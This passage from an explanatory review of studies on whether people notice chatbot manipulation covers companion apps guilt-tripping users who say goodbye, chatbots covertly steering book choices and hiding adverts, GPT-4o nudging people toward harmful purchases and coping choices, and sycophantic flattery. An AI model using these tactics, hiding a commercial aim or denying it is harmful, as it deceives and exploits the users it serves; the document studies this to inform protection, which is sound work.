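Other participants were concentrating on the task and paid little attention to the rest of a reply if it contained the answer they needed. Some were quicker to doubt themselves than the chatbot. One admitted she would have immediately assumed the AI was right to place her in the top 1–2% for intelligence, without any specific evidence. Another described a potentially biased suggestion as "objective fact".

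People also sometimes preferred the manipulative reply even when they noticed the pattern, as happened in 57 of the 310 cases (18%) in the generous count. Only 1 of 31 preferred the reply with product recommendations, compared with 8 of 25 for flattery and 10 of 19 for undisclosed training sources. One participant acknowledged that giving away paywalled articles might be bad for society but preferred it anyway.

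### Whether knowing about AI helps

Shi and colleagues found no clear trend between self-rated AI literacy and recognition of manipulation across all 34 participants, although the two who trusted the chatbot most in those examples had rated their own understanding of AI at 1 and 2 out of 5. The researchers warn readers against making much of the comparison between literacy and recognition.

This is weak evidence either way. In a sample of 34, a correlation has to be about 0.34 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The study also relied on a single question that asked people to rate how well they understood language models, and such answers reflect modesty as well as knowledge. For example, among the computer science students, one man rated himself 2 and another 5.

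A general understanding of AI also seems unlikely to help people much in noticing manipulation, because someone can know how a language model predicts the next word without knowing what guilt-tripping looks like or what a company gains from a longer conversation. The people who recognised the fake references and the product links were using more specific knowledge.

Knowledge of the topic may also matter. Some participants didn't know much about US election procedures or programming and found it hard to judge replies on those subjects, even after the interviewer had explained the background. But Shi and colleagues didn't measure expertise, and they saw no consistent sign that people who knew a subject did better.

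### Whom participants blamed

People usually blame the company when a website tricks them with a hidden opt-out button, but participants were less sure whom to blame when a chatbot was involved. For the fake counsellor, 22 blamed the company or its developers, 8 the model, 2 the user and 2 nobody. For the reply with invented references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six blamed users for the effects of flattery, one of whom said that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

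Some of this disagreement arises because it is hard to tell whether a chatbot's behaviour came from training or from an instruction. But in either case a company chooses to train and release the model, and Shi and colleagues argue that responsibility should rest with human organisations. One participant thought that a disclaimer about possible errors put the company in a "grey area", which suggests that such disclaimers can make people less sure whom to hold responsible.

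These answers matter to anyone who relies on user complaints to find manipulation, because users who blame themselves, or who think the model just behaves that way, have little reason to report it.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Ruth's chatbot began to pressure her when she mentioned leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* examines a smaller version of that moment, when a user says goodbye. Users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the very long ones, so an app can often tell that a user is about to leave.

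To see how companion apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with an app and then said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times with each of six apps, 1,200 times in all. The abstract calls these "real farewells", although only the apps' side of the conversations was real.

On average, 37.4% of replies were manipulative across PolyBuzz (59%), Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, had none, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The apps used these tactics even though the user said goodbye after only four exchanges.

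The raters sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and the researchers tested five of those tactics. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of the five manipulative ones. They could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 different people read a single goodbye and its reply, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

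| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average seconds stayed | Wish to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply | A plain goodbye | – | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 60 |
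| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | The chatbot "grabs" the user's arm | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

### Why people stayed

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than the neutral reply did. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, with people sending an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times the engagement refers to messages. The difference in time was about 82 seconds, which is small for one evening but could add up for someone who says goodbye to the app every night.

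The extra engagement after the "one more thing" message went along with curiosity. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after all five tactics but not for extra time, probably because people sent a quick retort and left. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement, although people may need more than 15 minutes with a chatbot before they feel guilty about leaving it, and Ruth had been talking to hers for much longer.

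The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, even to a chatbot that had pretended to grab them, and one suggested talking again after eight in the evening. Others were less polite, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

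In a further experiment with 1,160 people, which tested only the "one more thing" message, the message worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. Part of the effect may come from the setting, since participants had just followed a series of instructions and may have thought the message was part of the task.

### Which tactics people called manipulative

The people who read the replies rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they held only some of them against the company. Emotional neglect and coercive restraint made them readier to quit the app, warn others about it, hold the company liable and say that it deserved a lawsuit. Pressure to respond made them readier only to quit and to warn others. "You're leaving already?" made them readier only to hold the company liable, and the "one more thing" message had no significant effect on any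 of the four responses.

So the most effective tactic also did the company the least harm. When the researchers asked directly, readers did see manipulation in the "one more thing" message, but they didn't seem to think it was worth getting upset about. These ratings don't quite support the paper's suggestion that subtle tactics of this kind may prolong use "without detection".

This only partly fits the persuasion knowledge model. Across all the tactics, people who saw more manipulation in a message also tended to think worse of the company, as the model predicts. Something else must have offset this for the "one more thing" message, and the researchers suggest it was the message's polite and positive tone. A company that wanted to keep users talking without annoying them could learn from this, and so could an auditor deciding which replies to look for first.

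The experiment has an important gap, however, because the people who stayed to hear one more thing never rated how manipulative it was. The ratings came from others who were never tempted to stay. The messages of those who stayed give some indication of how they felt, since only about 4% of those who kept writing after that reply reacted negatively, compared with 33% after coercive restraint. Some people also recognized the manipulation without being prompted. After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, and people in the discussion called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive" and compared it with former partners.

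### Older adults and teenagers

The people Shi and colleagues interviewed were all between 18 and 29, had used a chatbot at least five times in the previous month and were mostly students or graduates. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a 70-year-old who has just installed a companion app would respond. The last two experiments in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* used nationally representative samples of US adults, with average ages of about 42 and 46, so the findings about goodbyes come from a much broader group.

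Neither study included anyone under 18, although teenagers make up a large share of companion-app users and the researchers who studied goodbyes name them as a priority for future work. In the interviews, 31 of 34 adults saw what was wrong in a scenario where a Disney princess character turned sexual with a 14-year-old, but a 14-year-old who had chosen to talk to the character might see it differently.

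## What people notice while a chatbot is steering them

People who compared finished replies recognised about two-thirds of the manipulative patterns, but those replies weren't addressed to them. In three experiments, researchers had a chatbot steer people towards a book, a brand or a bad decision. Most people did not notice, although the results conflict on exactly what they missed.

### Choosing a book

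For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, researchers at Princeton asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A fifth of the books they saw were sponsored. The software picked the sponsored books at random, so they suited people no better than the others, and someone unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

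The study had five arms:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top without saying so.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the researchers told the chatbot to talk people into choosing sponsored books.
- **Label and warning:** the chatbot had the same task, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some products, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
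- **Covert persuasion:** the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

In the four chat arms, the chatbot ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. The researchers found no significant differences between the models in how often people chose a sponsored book.

| Arm | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of the books they named that were sponsored | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
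|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Covert persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to what people chose. But measured against the 20% expected by chance, telling the chatbot to persuade people changed the choices of roughly 41 in every 100, and the covert version changed those of about 21.

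The label and warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The interval runs from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so labels may help. But more than half of the people given the label and warning still chose a book the chatbot was promoting. The researchers ran the labelled and covert arms two weeks after finishing the other three, so comparisons between the two batches are slightly less reliable than comparisons within them.

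### Who felt steered

After choosing, people said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. A person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

The 17.9% in the persuasion arm combines two results: 22.3% of people reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored (0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179). It is not the share of people who caught the chatbot. In some other rows, the product differs slightly from the reported figure because the researchers averaged each figure over the five models. The combined figure is low mainly because most people did not feel steered at all, while those who did usually knew towards what.

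The score also leaves out how often people report bias when there is hardly any. In the search arm, 47 of 402 people reported bias, and in the chat placement arm, 43 of 403 did. The books they named were sponsored 24% and 38% of the time, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. So about 11% of people say they noticed something even when the promotion has barely any effect. A few of them may have spotted that sponsored books came first, as they did in both arms, so this isn't a pure false-alarm rate.

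The persuasion arm's 22.3% is about 12 points above chat placement. The covert arm's 14.6% (59 of 403 people) is 4 points above it, with an interval from −2.4 to 10.4. If chat placement stands in for ordinary conversations, d′ is about 0.48 for the persuasion arm and 0.19 for the covert arm, where the margin of error includes zero. People were reluctant to report bias, with a criterion of about 1.0 in the persuasion arm, so some may have had suspicions too weak to mention.

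A few people did notice the covert chatbot's bias, though too few to stand out clearly in the overall rate of reported bias. Those who reported bias in that arm named sponsored books 68% of the time, and the arm's detection score was significantly higher than the score for chat placement, by about 6 points.

These figures also give a minimum for undetected steering. Even if everyone who reported bias in the persuasion arm was among the 41 in 100 whose choice the chatbot changed, it would still have steered about 19 in 100 who reported no bias.

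The results for the group shown labels are harder to interpret. Only 39.9% reported bias, although everyone in the group had received a warning and the labels were visible throughout. The researchers suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the way the chatbot argued. Some may also have answered "no" because they didn't think of openly declared advertising as bias, so we can't assume that the other 60% all missed it.

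### Praise for one book and faint praise for the rest

The researchers used three language models to classify how the chatbots described each book, after checking that the models largely agreed with human coders. In the persuasion arm, the chatbots used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for unsponsored ones, and tied sponsored books to the reader's own tastes 65 points more often. Demonstrably false claims were rare.

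But how the chatbots described the other books predicted people's choices better than the praise did. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached caveats to the alternatives or described them so flatly that people had no reason to want them. The researchers didn't vary these tactics, so they can't be sure that the tactics caused the choices. Praise was also so common that its effect would have been hard to detect.

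When the researchers told the chatbots to conceal what they were doing, the contrast between sponsored and other books became smaller. Descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer than the others, down from 67. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, but the gap in caveats fell only from 55 to 38.

Few people noticed the steering, partly because they would have had to spot that the chatbot was lukewarm about the books they didn't choose. Each lukewarm description could pass as an honest opinion, whereas a guilt trip or a false deadline is something a reader can point to.

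### What changed when people found out

Before the debriefing, 30% to 39% of people in each group kept their book rather than take a dollar. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again.

In the persuasion arm, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had first kept the book gave it up for the dollar, or about one in six, while 5 people switched from the dollar to the book. In the search arm, 10 of about 133 gave up the book, or one in thirteen. The researchers interpreted the small overall change as a sign that the chatbots had created "genuine conviction".

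The choice they offered can't show that. People could exchange the book for a dollar but not for an unpromoted book, and the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Someone who felt tricked might still prefer a novel she was mildly interested in to a dollar. Most people in every group had already taken the dollar, so they had no book left to give up.

The drop was as large in the label arm as in the other two persuasion arms, even though people in the label arm already knew about the sponsorship. The debriefing described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, and some people may have reacted to that description more than to any new fact about their book.

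### Adverts woven into the answers

People might expect a sales pitch in a book recommendation, but they have less reason to expect one in a meal plan or a cover letter. Tang, Sun and colleagues tested adverts in places like these in *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later published in a journal as *Ads that Talk Back* (2025).

Researchers built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT, inferred a profile of each user from the conversation and inserted a product into any reply where it was remotely relevant. They told the 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Each person completed three set tasks and one of their own, then used the chatbot freely for a few minutes. One group had a chatbot without adverts, another had unlabelled adverts, and a third had a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained an advert. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half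 used the older GPT-3.5, so each of the six arms had about 30 people.

In the four arms with adverts, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. One participant had seen Coursera and LinkedIn in the replies but "never felt it was sponsored", and assumed that the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Another had noticed Marvel in a story and thought it fitted. These participants noticed the brands but failed at inferring the aim, one of the four steps from sensing influence to resisting it.

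About half of the people who had the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four clicked it. According to the paper's introduction, 49% of people with the disclosure "did not notice any ads", but in the results this figure matches the share who missed the link, so it shouldn't be quoted as the share who missed the advertising.

Tang and colleagues also asked people to rate their chatbot before mentioning advertising. People rated GPT-4o with unlabelled adverts the most credible, helpful, convincing and relevant, above GPT-4o without adverts. Labelling the adverts lowered all its ratings, though people still found the labelled version more credible and helpful than the one without adverts. The adverts may have raised ratings partly because they came with links, which some people mistook for references. One person wrote that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from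 credible sources".

Each person used only one chatbot, so nobody compared a reply with an advert to the same reply without one, and with about 30 people per arm, small differences in ratings could be due to chance. The ratings therefore don't establish that people prefer replies with adverts. The adverts also didn't help the weaker model, GPT-3.5. Participants who used it with unlabelled adverts felt more negative about the products than any other group. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge answers to a standard set of tasks, and it scored the advertising version of a smaller model lower in every category.

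People noticed the adverts mostly when they interfered with the task. In one cover letter, the chatbot wrote that the applicant had made classroom materials with "platforms like Canva", and the applicant reported this as a problem. Another participant had to ask repeatedly for a letter without product links. Thirty-four people in the advert groups found the adverts inconvenient in writing tasks. Some people also noticed because they knew what ChatGPT normally does, and one said it was obvious "because most LLMs do not do that". Almost everyone in the study had used ChatGPT before, so this knowledge was widespread, but it will be less useful if adverts become normal.

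About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising, and one demanded to know whether it was a "spokesbot" for a fish company it had mentioned three times. Asking isn't a reliable way to find out, though. One participant who asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise reported that it said no. Ruth could get the same answer if she asked her wellbeing app whether it was trying to stop her cancelling.

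Participants' opinions changed when the researchers asked about advertising. They called it manipulative, intrusive and biased, and some who discovered the disclosure said they felt angry and tricked. Participants had given good ratings earlier without connecting the products with a sponsor, so those ratings didn't mean they accepted the advertising.

This chatbot's steering was probably easier to notice than a commercial chatbot's would be, since products came up nearly eight times in an average conversation. A company that wanted to keep its users would presumably have its chatbot mention products less often.

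### Advice with a hidden target

Choices of books and brands are fairly harmless, but in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o pushed people towards options that would have been bad for them had the decisions been real. Half of the 233 participants dealt with purchases (a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication, an online clothes shop) and half with emotional problems (low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend, criticism at work).

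Each scenario came with four options, one good and three harmful. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price and hidden subscription costs. For emotional problems, the harmful options were avoidance, venting, and self-blame. People rated the options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

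One group used a neutral chatbot. Another used a manipulative one, which was told it would earn 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third group's chatbot had the same instructions plus a list of 11 manipulation tactics. All three chatbots were given the person's scores on a short personality test.

| | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
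|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: called the chatbot helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
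| Emotional problems: called the chatbot helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

Even with the neutral chatbot, people moved to a harmful option in more than a quarter of purchases, counting switches from one harmful option to another. The abstract gives this figure as 35.8%, which contradicts the paper's results. By either figure, people moved to a harmful option far more often with the manipulative chatbots.

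Sabour and colleagues argue that people were largely unaware of the manipulation because they rated the manipulative chatbots about as helpful as the neutral one. That is true of the manipulative chatbot without a list of tactics, but for purchases, people were significantly less likely to call the one with the list helpful. Ratings of how personalised, sound and informative the chatbots were didn't differ significantly, but with about 39 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Helpfulness ratings are also only indirect evidence about awareness, because someone can find a chatbot helpful and still notice that it is steering them.

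The comments are better evidence, because the researchers asked only about overall impressions, not about hidden motives. Across both kinds of scenario, 23 of the 154 people (15%) with a manipulative chatbot mentioned signs of influence, compared with 1 of 79 with a neutral one. People leave things out when they answer open questions, so the share who noticed was probably higher than 15%.

For purchases, people mentioned influence about twice as often when the chatbot had the list of tactics, although the list didn't make it more effective. The difference isn't statistically significant, but if it is real, textbook tactics make a chatbot's influence easier to notice. The chatbot seldom used guilt or urgency. Its most common tactic by far was to make people feel good about the harmful option, which it did in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems. People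 who spot manipulation because it annoys them would have had few cues.

Ruth's situation is closer to the emotional scenarios, where people mentioned influence less often. But unlike Ruth, who was lonely herself, these participants were reading about somebody else's quarrel, and the researchers had screened out people with mental health conditions. We don't know whether people notice influence more or less when the problem is their own.

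### Why people notice more in examples

In one scenario, Shi and colleagues showed people a chatbot promoting Amazon products, and 31 of 34 (91%) recognised the promotion. The closest comparison is the experiment with books, where 22% reported bias when the chatbot openly pushed certain books and 15% when it hid that it was doing so.

Some of this gap arises because the interviews used clear-cut examples, while the chatbots in the book experiment had to offer believable recommendations. The instruction to conceal the persuasion cut reported bias by about a third, so how blatant the steering is clearly matters. But readers still did better than targets on d′, a measure of detection that allows for false alarms. The trained annotators who read transcripts for Contro and colleagues had a d′ of about 2.3, compared with 0.48 for the people choosing books, though training must account for some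 of the difference.

The neutral reply beside each example probably helped readers a lot, because much of the steering in the book experiment consisted of differences in emphasis. A person can't tell that a description is less enthusiastic than usual without knowing how the chatbot would otherwise have described the book. People in the chat arms had several descriptions side by side and could have noticed that one was much longer and more enthusiastic, but a good recommendation for a book that suited them would look the same.

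Inattention is a less complete explanation. It could explain why half of people overlooked the "Sponsored" link while writing stories and cover letters, but it doesn't explain why people who saw the brand names and remembered them afterwards still didn't recognize them as advertising.

Trust might explain that conclusion. In the advert study, about two-thirds of all participants trusted the chatbot, and people who trust a source readily find innocent explanations for anything odd in it. But none of the three experiments varied trust, so the evidence for this explanation is mostly what people said. The book experiment also provides slight evidence against it. If people were less wary of chatbots in particular, they should have reported bias less often in the chat placement arm than on the search page, but the rates were almost the same (10.7% and 11.7%). This isn't a strong test, though, because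 there was little to notice in either arm.

The fourth difference is that the interviewers prompted people to look for manipulation while the reply was in front of them. In the book experiment, the researchers also asked directly, but only after the conversation, when people had to rely on memory. The experiment does offer some evidence that prompting helps. When a label and warning told people beforehand what to look for, reported bias rose from 22.3% to 39.9%, about a quarter of the way to the 91% in the interviews. The comparison is rough because the label also pointed out the promoted books, which left people less to notice for themselves.

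Nobody has yet separated these explanations by showing the same conversations to both groups. The Princeton researchers could show the 404 transcripts from their persuasion arm to new readers and ask them the same question about bias. If about 22% said yes, the high recognition in the interviews would come mainly from the choice of examples. If most said yes, the original participants would have missed bias that was obvious to people who weren't busy choosing a book.

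## Whether noticing keeps people from being moved

Most people who chose a book while talking to a persuasive chatbot didn't notice that it was steering them. If they had noticed, they might have chosen a different book, or they might have chosen the same one anyway. Teaching people to notice manipulation protects them only if noticing changes their choices reasonably often.

### Four combinations

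Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to sell an extended warranty with every washing machine. The chatbot tells four customers that a single breakdown can wreck a family's budget.

| | Declines the warranty | Buys the warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the scare tactic | Amir sees what the chatbot is doing and says no | Beth sees it too, but can't shake off the worry |
| Doesn't recognise it | Carl finds the advice kind, but his landlord pays for repairs | Dana finds the advice kind and follows it |

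Amir and Beth get the same score on a test of recognition, although Beth paid for something she didn't want. If the test measures resistance instead, Amir scores the same as Carl, even though Carl will be easy to manipulate once he has to pay for his own repairs.

Even if a researcher runs both tests on the same customers, the totals alone can't show whether noticing protected them. Suppose 30 of 100 customers recognise the tactic and 40 buy the warranty. If 12 of the buyers recognised it, then 40% of those who noticed bought the warranty (12 of 30), as did 40% of those who didn't (28 of 70), so noticing made no difference. With the same totals, if only 3 of the buyers recognised it, then 10% of those who noticed bought the warranty, compared with 53% of those who didn't, and noticing looks like good protection.

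Even the second result could mislead. Customers who never wanted a warranty may have more attention to spare for the chatbot's tricks. If so, their lack of interest both protected them and helped them notice. To find out whether noticing itself helps, researchers have to make a randomly chosen group notice the tricks and compare that group with the rest.

### Manipulative language and changes of mind

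Shen and colleagues looked for a link between how manipulative a conversation was and how far it changed people's minds. Before and after the conversation, their 1,035 participants rated, from 0 to 100, a statement related to the chatbot's aim. For example, someone who asked whether to start investing rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the investments are high-risk.

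In two of the six groups the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, in two it had a benign one, such as encouraging healthy coping, and in two it had no hidden aim. In one group of each pair, the chatbot also tailored its replies to the person's background and personality. A chatbot with a hidden aim, harmful or benign, received three randomly chosen tactics at every turn, such as guilt or scarcity, and could use one or none.

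People's ratings changed by 15.7 points on average. This figure counts movement in either direction and pools all six groups, including the two with no hidden aim, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. The paper doesn't give an average for each group. Its closest figure is an odds ratio of 2.01 for moving towards the harmful belief when the chatbot had a harmful aim, but it doesn't state which groups served as the comparison. The paper describes these people as "twice as likely" to move that way, which overstates the result. If 35% of the comparison group moved towards the harmful belief, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 52%, rather than 70%.

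Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation, using the instructions from four earlier methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had essentially no correlation with the size of a person's belief shift (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation in belief shift.

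Manipulative tactics may still work, because the researchers compared most of these scores with the size of the shift and ignored its direction. A balanced conversation might move some people up 15 points and others down 15 as they think the question through, while a manipulative one moves everybody 15 points towards the chatbot's aim. The shifts would be the same size, so even a perfect detector of manipulation would fail this test.

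A detector's score also doesn't measure a person's suspicion. Participants' own ratings of how manipulative their chatbot had seemed would come closer, and would show whether the people who felt manipulated moved less. The paper doesn't report those ratings, but the dataset is public, so somebody else could check.

Language models did better when asked to predict the belief shift directly. The researchers gave four models each conversation and the person's first rating, and the models' predictions correlated with the actual shifts at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's age, personality and values made little difference.

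The predictions are less impressive when measured in points. GPT-4o was off by 14.3 points on average, while a prediction of no change for everyone would have been off by 15.7. Llama 3.1, without the personal details, was off by 16.6, which is worse than predicting no change. Part of the correlation may also come from the first rating alone, since someone who starts at 95 has far more room to move down than up.

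### More manipulative replies, much the same result

Akbulut and colleagues varied the amount of manipulation directly in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between two fictitious investment funds, or compared two fictitious food supplements.

One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden aim, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions not to deceive anyone. A second group talked to a chatbot with the same kind of aim and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. The third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to a chatbot.

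In the policy conversations, a language model checked every reply for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot with instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. These rates are approximate because the model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

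The shares below are based on the paper's counts of people who moved towards the chatbot's or the cards' side. "Strengthened" means that people who were neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. "Changed sides" means that people who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

| | Cards | Hidden aim only | Hidden aim and manipulative cues |
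|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy, more than three times as many replies contained cues, but people's views shifted by about the same amount. The study was large enough to make this fairly convincing, at least for people who already leaned the chatbot's way. The 95% interval for the extra share whose views strengthened runs from −4 to 6 percentage points. The interval for the extra share who changed sides runs from −2 to 10, so a moderate effect is still possible there.

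The instructions to manipulate did lead more people to strengthen their views in the finance experiments and to change sides in the health experiments. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear how much more manipulative the replies on money and health were. The paper concludes only that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict how far people move.

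Some cues may backfire. People were less likely to end up on the chatbot's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it spoke ill of other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. People may notice a guilt trip and resist it, or the chatbot may have turned to guilt because they were already resisting. The correlations fit both explanations. They are also exploratory, with no correction for the number of comparisons.

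Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had been balanced and objective, though not whether they felt manipulated. On policy, the chatbot instructed to manipulate scored 3.5 out of 5 and the other scored 3.7. With nearly 1,200 people in each group, that gap is unlikely to be chance, so people may have sensed slightly more bias in the more manipulative chatbot. Yet both groups moved equally far and rated their chatbots equally helpful. Both scores are also above the middle of the scale, even though the chatbots' only task was to argue for one side.

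A study that measures only beliefs can make people look more resistant than they are. In the policy and health experiments, participants in India were less likely than those elsewhere to strengthen their views but more likely to act, for instance by offering to sign a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

### Whether people object to what they notice

One might expect people who notice and dislike manipulation to complain, or at least to give the chatbot a bad rating. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, examined what users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude do in practice. They used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act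 against their values.

This is a broader idea than manipulation, because Claude needn't have had any aim and users often asked for what they got. Some wanted to hear that their partner was a narcissist, and others had Claude write their love messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

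The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of risk.

When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations better than average, but users who had acted against their own values rated theirs far below average. In the main set of conversations, most users with false beliefs went on believing them, and some had ended relationships or lost money over imaginary conspiracies. Some of those who had acted against their values had sent a message drafted by Claude and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

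The method partly explains the low ratings, because the researchers often identified this kind of harm by the user's expressions of regret. The regret still shows that these users recognised something was wrong only after they had sent the message. A questionnaire at the end of a study could count them as people who noticed, even though they noticed too late to avoid sending it.

The high ratings are harder to interpret because only some users rate their conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. An experiment can address the second problem by randomly assigning people to different replies, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

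In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where others had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. For half of them, the chatbot had instructions to treat their behaviour as justified, and for the other half, as unjustified.

After the live conversations, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced they were in the right than people who had used the other one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated their chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In their written comments, people called the two chatbots objective, fair or unbiased about equally often.

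That last result suggests that many people didn't recognise the sycophancy. If so, their good ratings don't mean that they approve of flattery, since they thought they were getting an honest opinion. But in the interviews by Shi and colleagues, 8 of the 25 people who recognised the flattery still preferred the flattering reply. This is a problem for any developer who trains a model on such ratings, because a thumbs up doesn't show whether the person recognised the flattery.

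The live experiment had no neutral chatbot, which weakens the evidence that people are drawn to flattery. The alternative was a chatbot that treated the user as in the wrong from the start, although nobody knew who had really been at fault. People may just have disliked the unfair criticism. They also rated their own behaviour only after the conversation, so part of the one-point gap could come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. A third chatbot that asked questions and took no side would have shown how much each of the other two contributed to the gap.

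Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people's preferences may change once they can see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that people need much protection, partly because the effects look small. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the typical person's rating hardly changed, and the average net change was about 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly 3 points out of 100. A smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same result.

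But this average pools chatbots with different aims. If chatbots with harmful aims pushed people one way and some with benign aims pushed them the other way, the shifts would partly cancel out. The average is therefore a poor measure of a harmful chatbot's effect on its users. The study's mild topics may also have kept the effects small.

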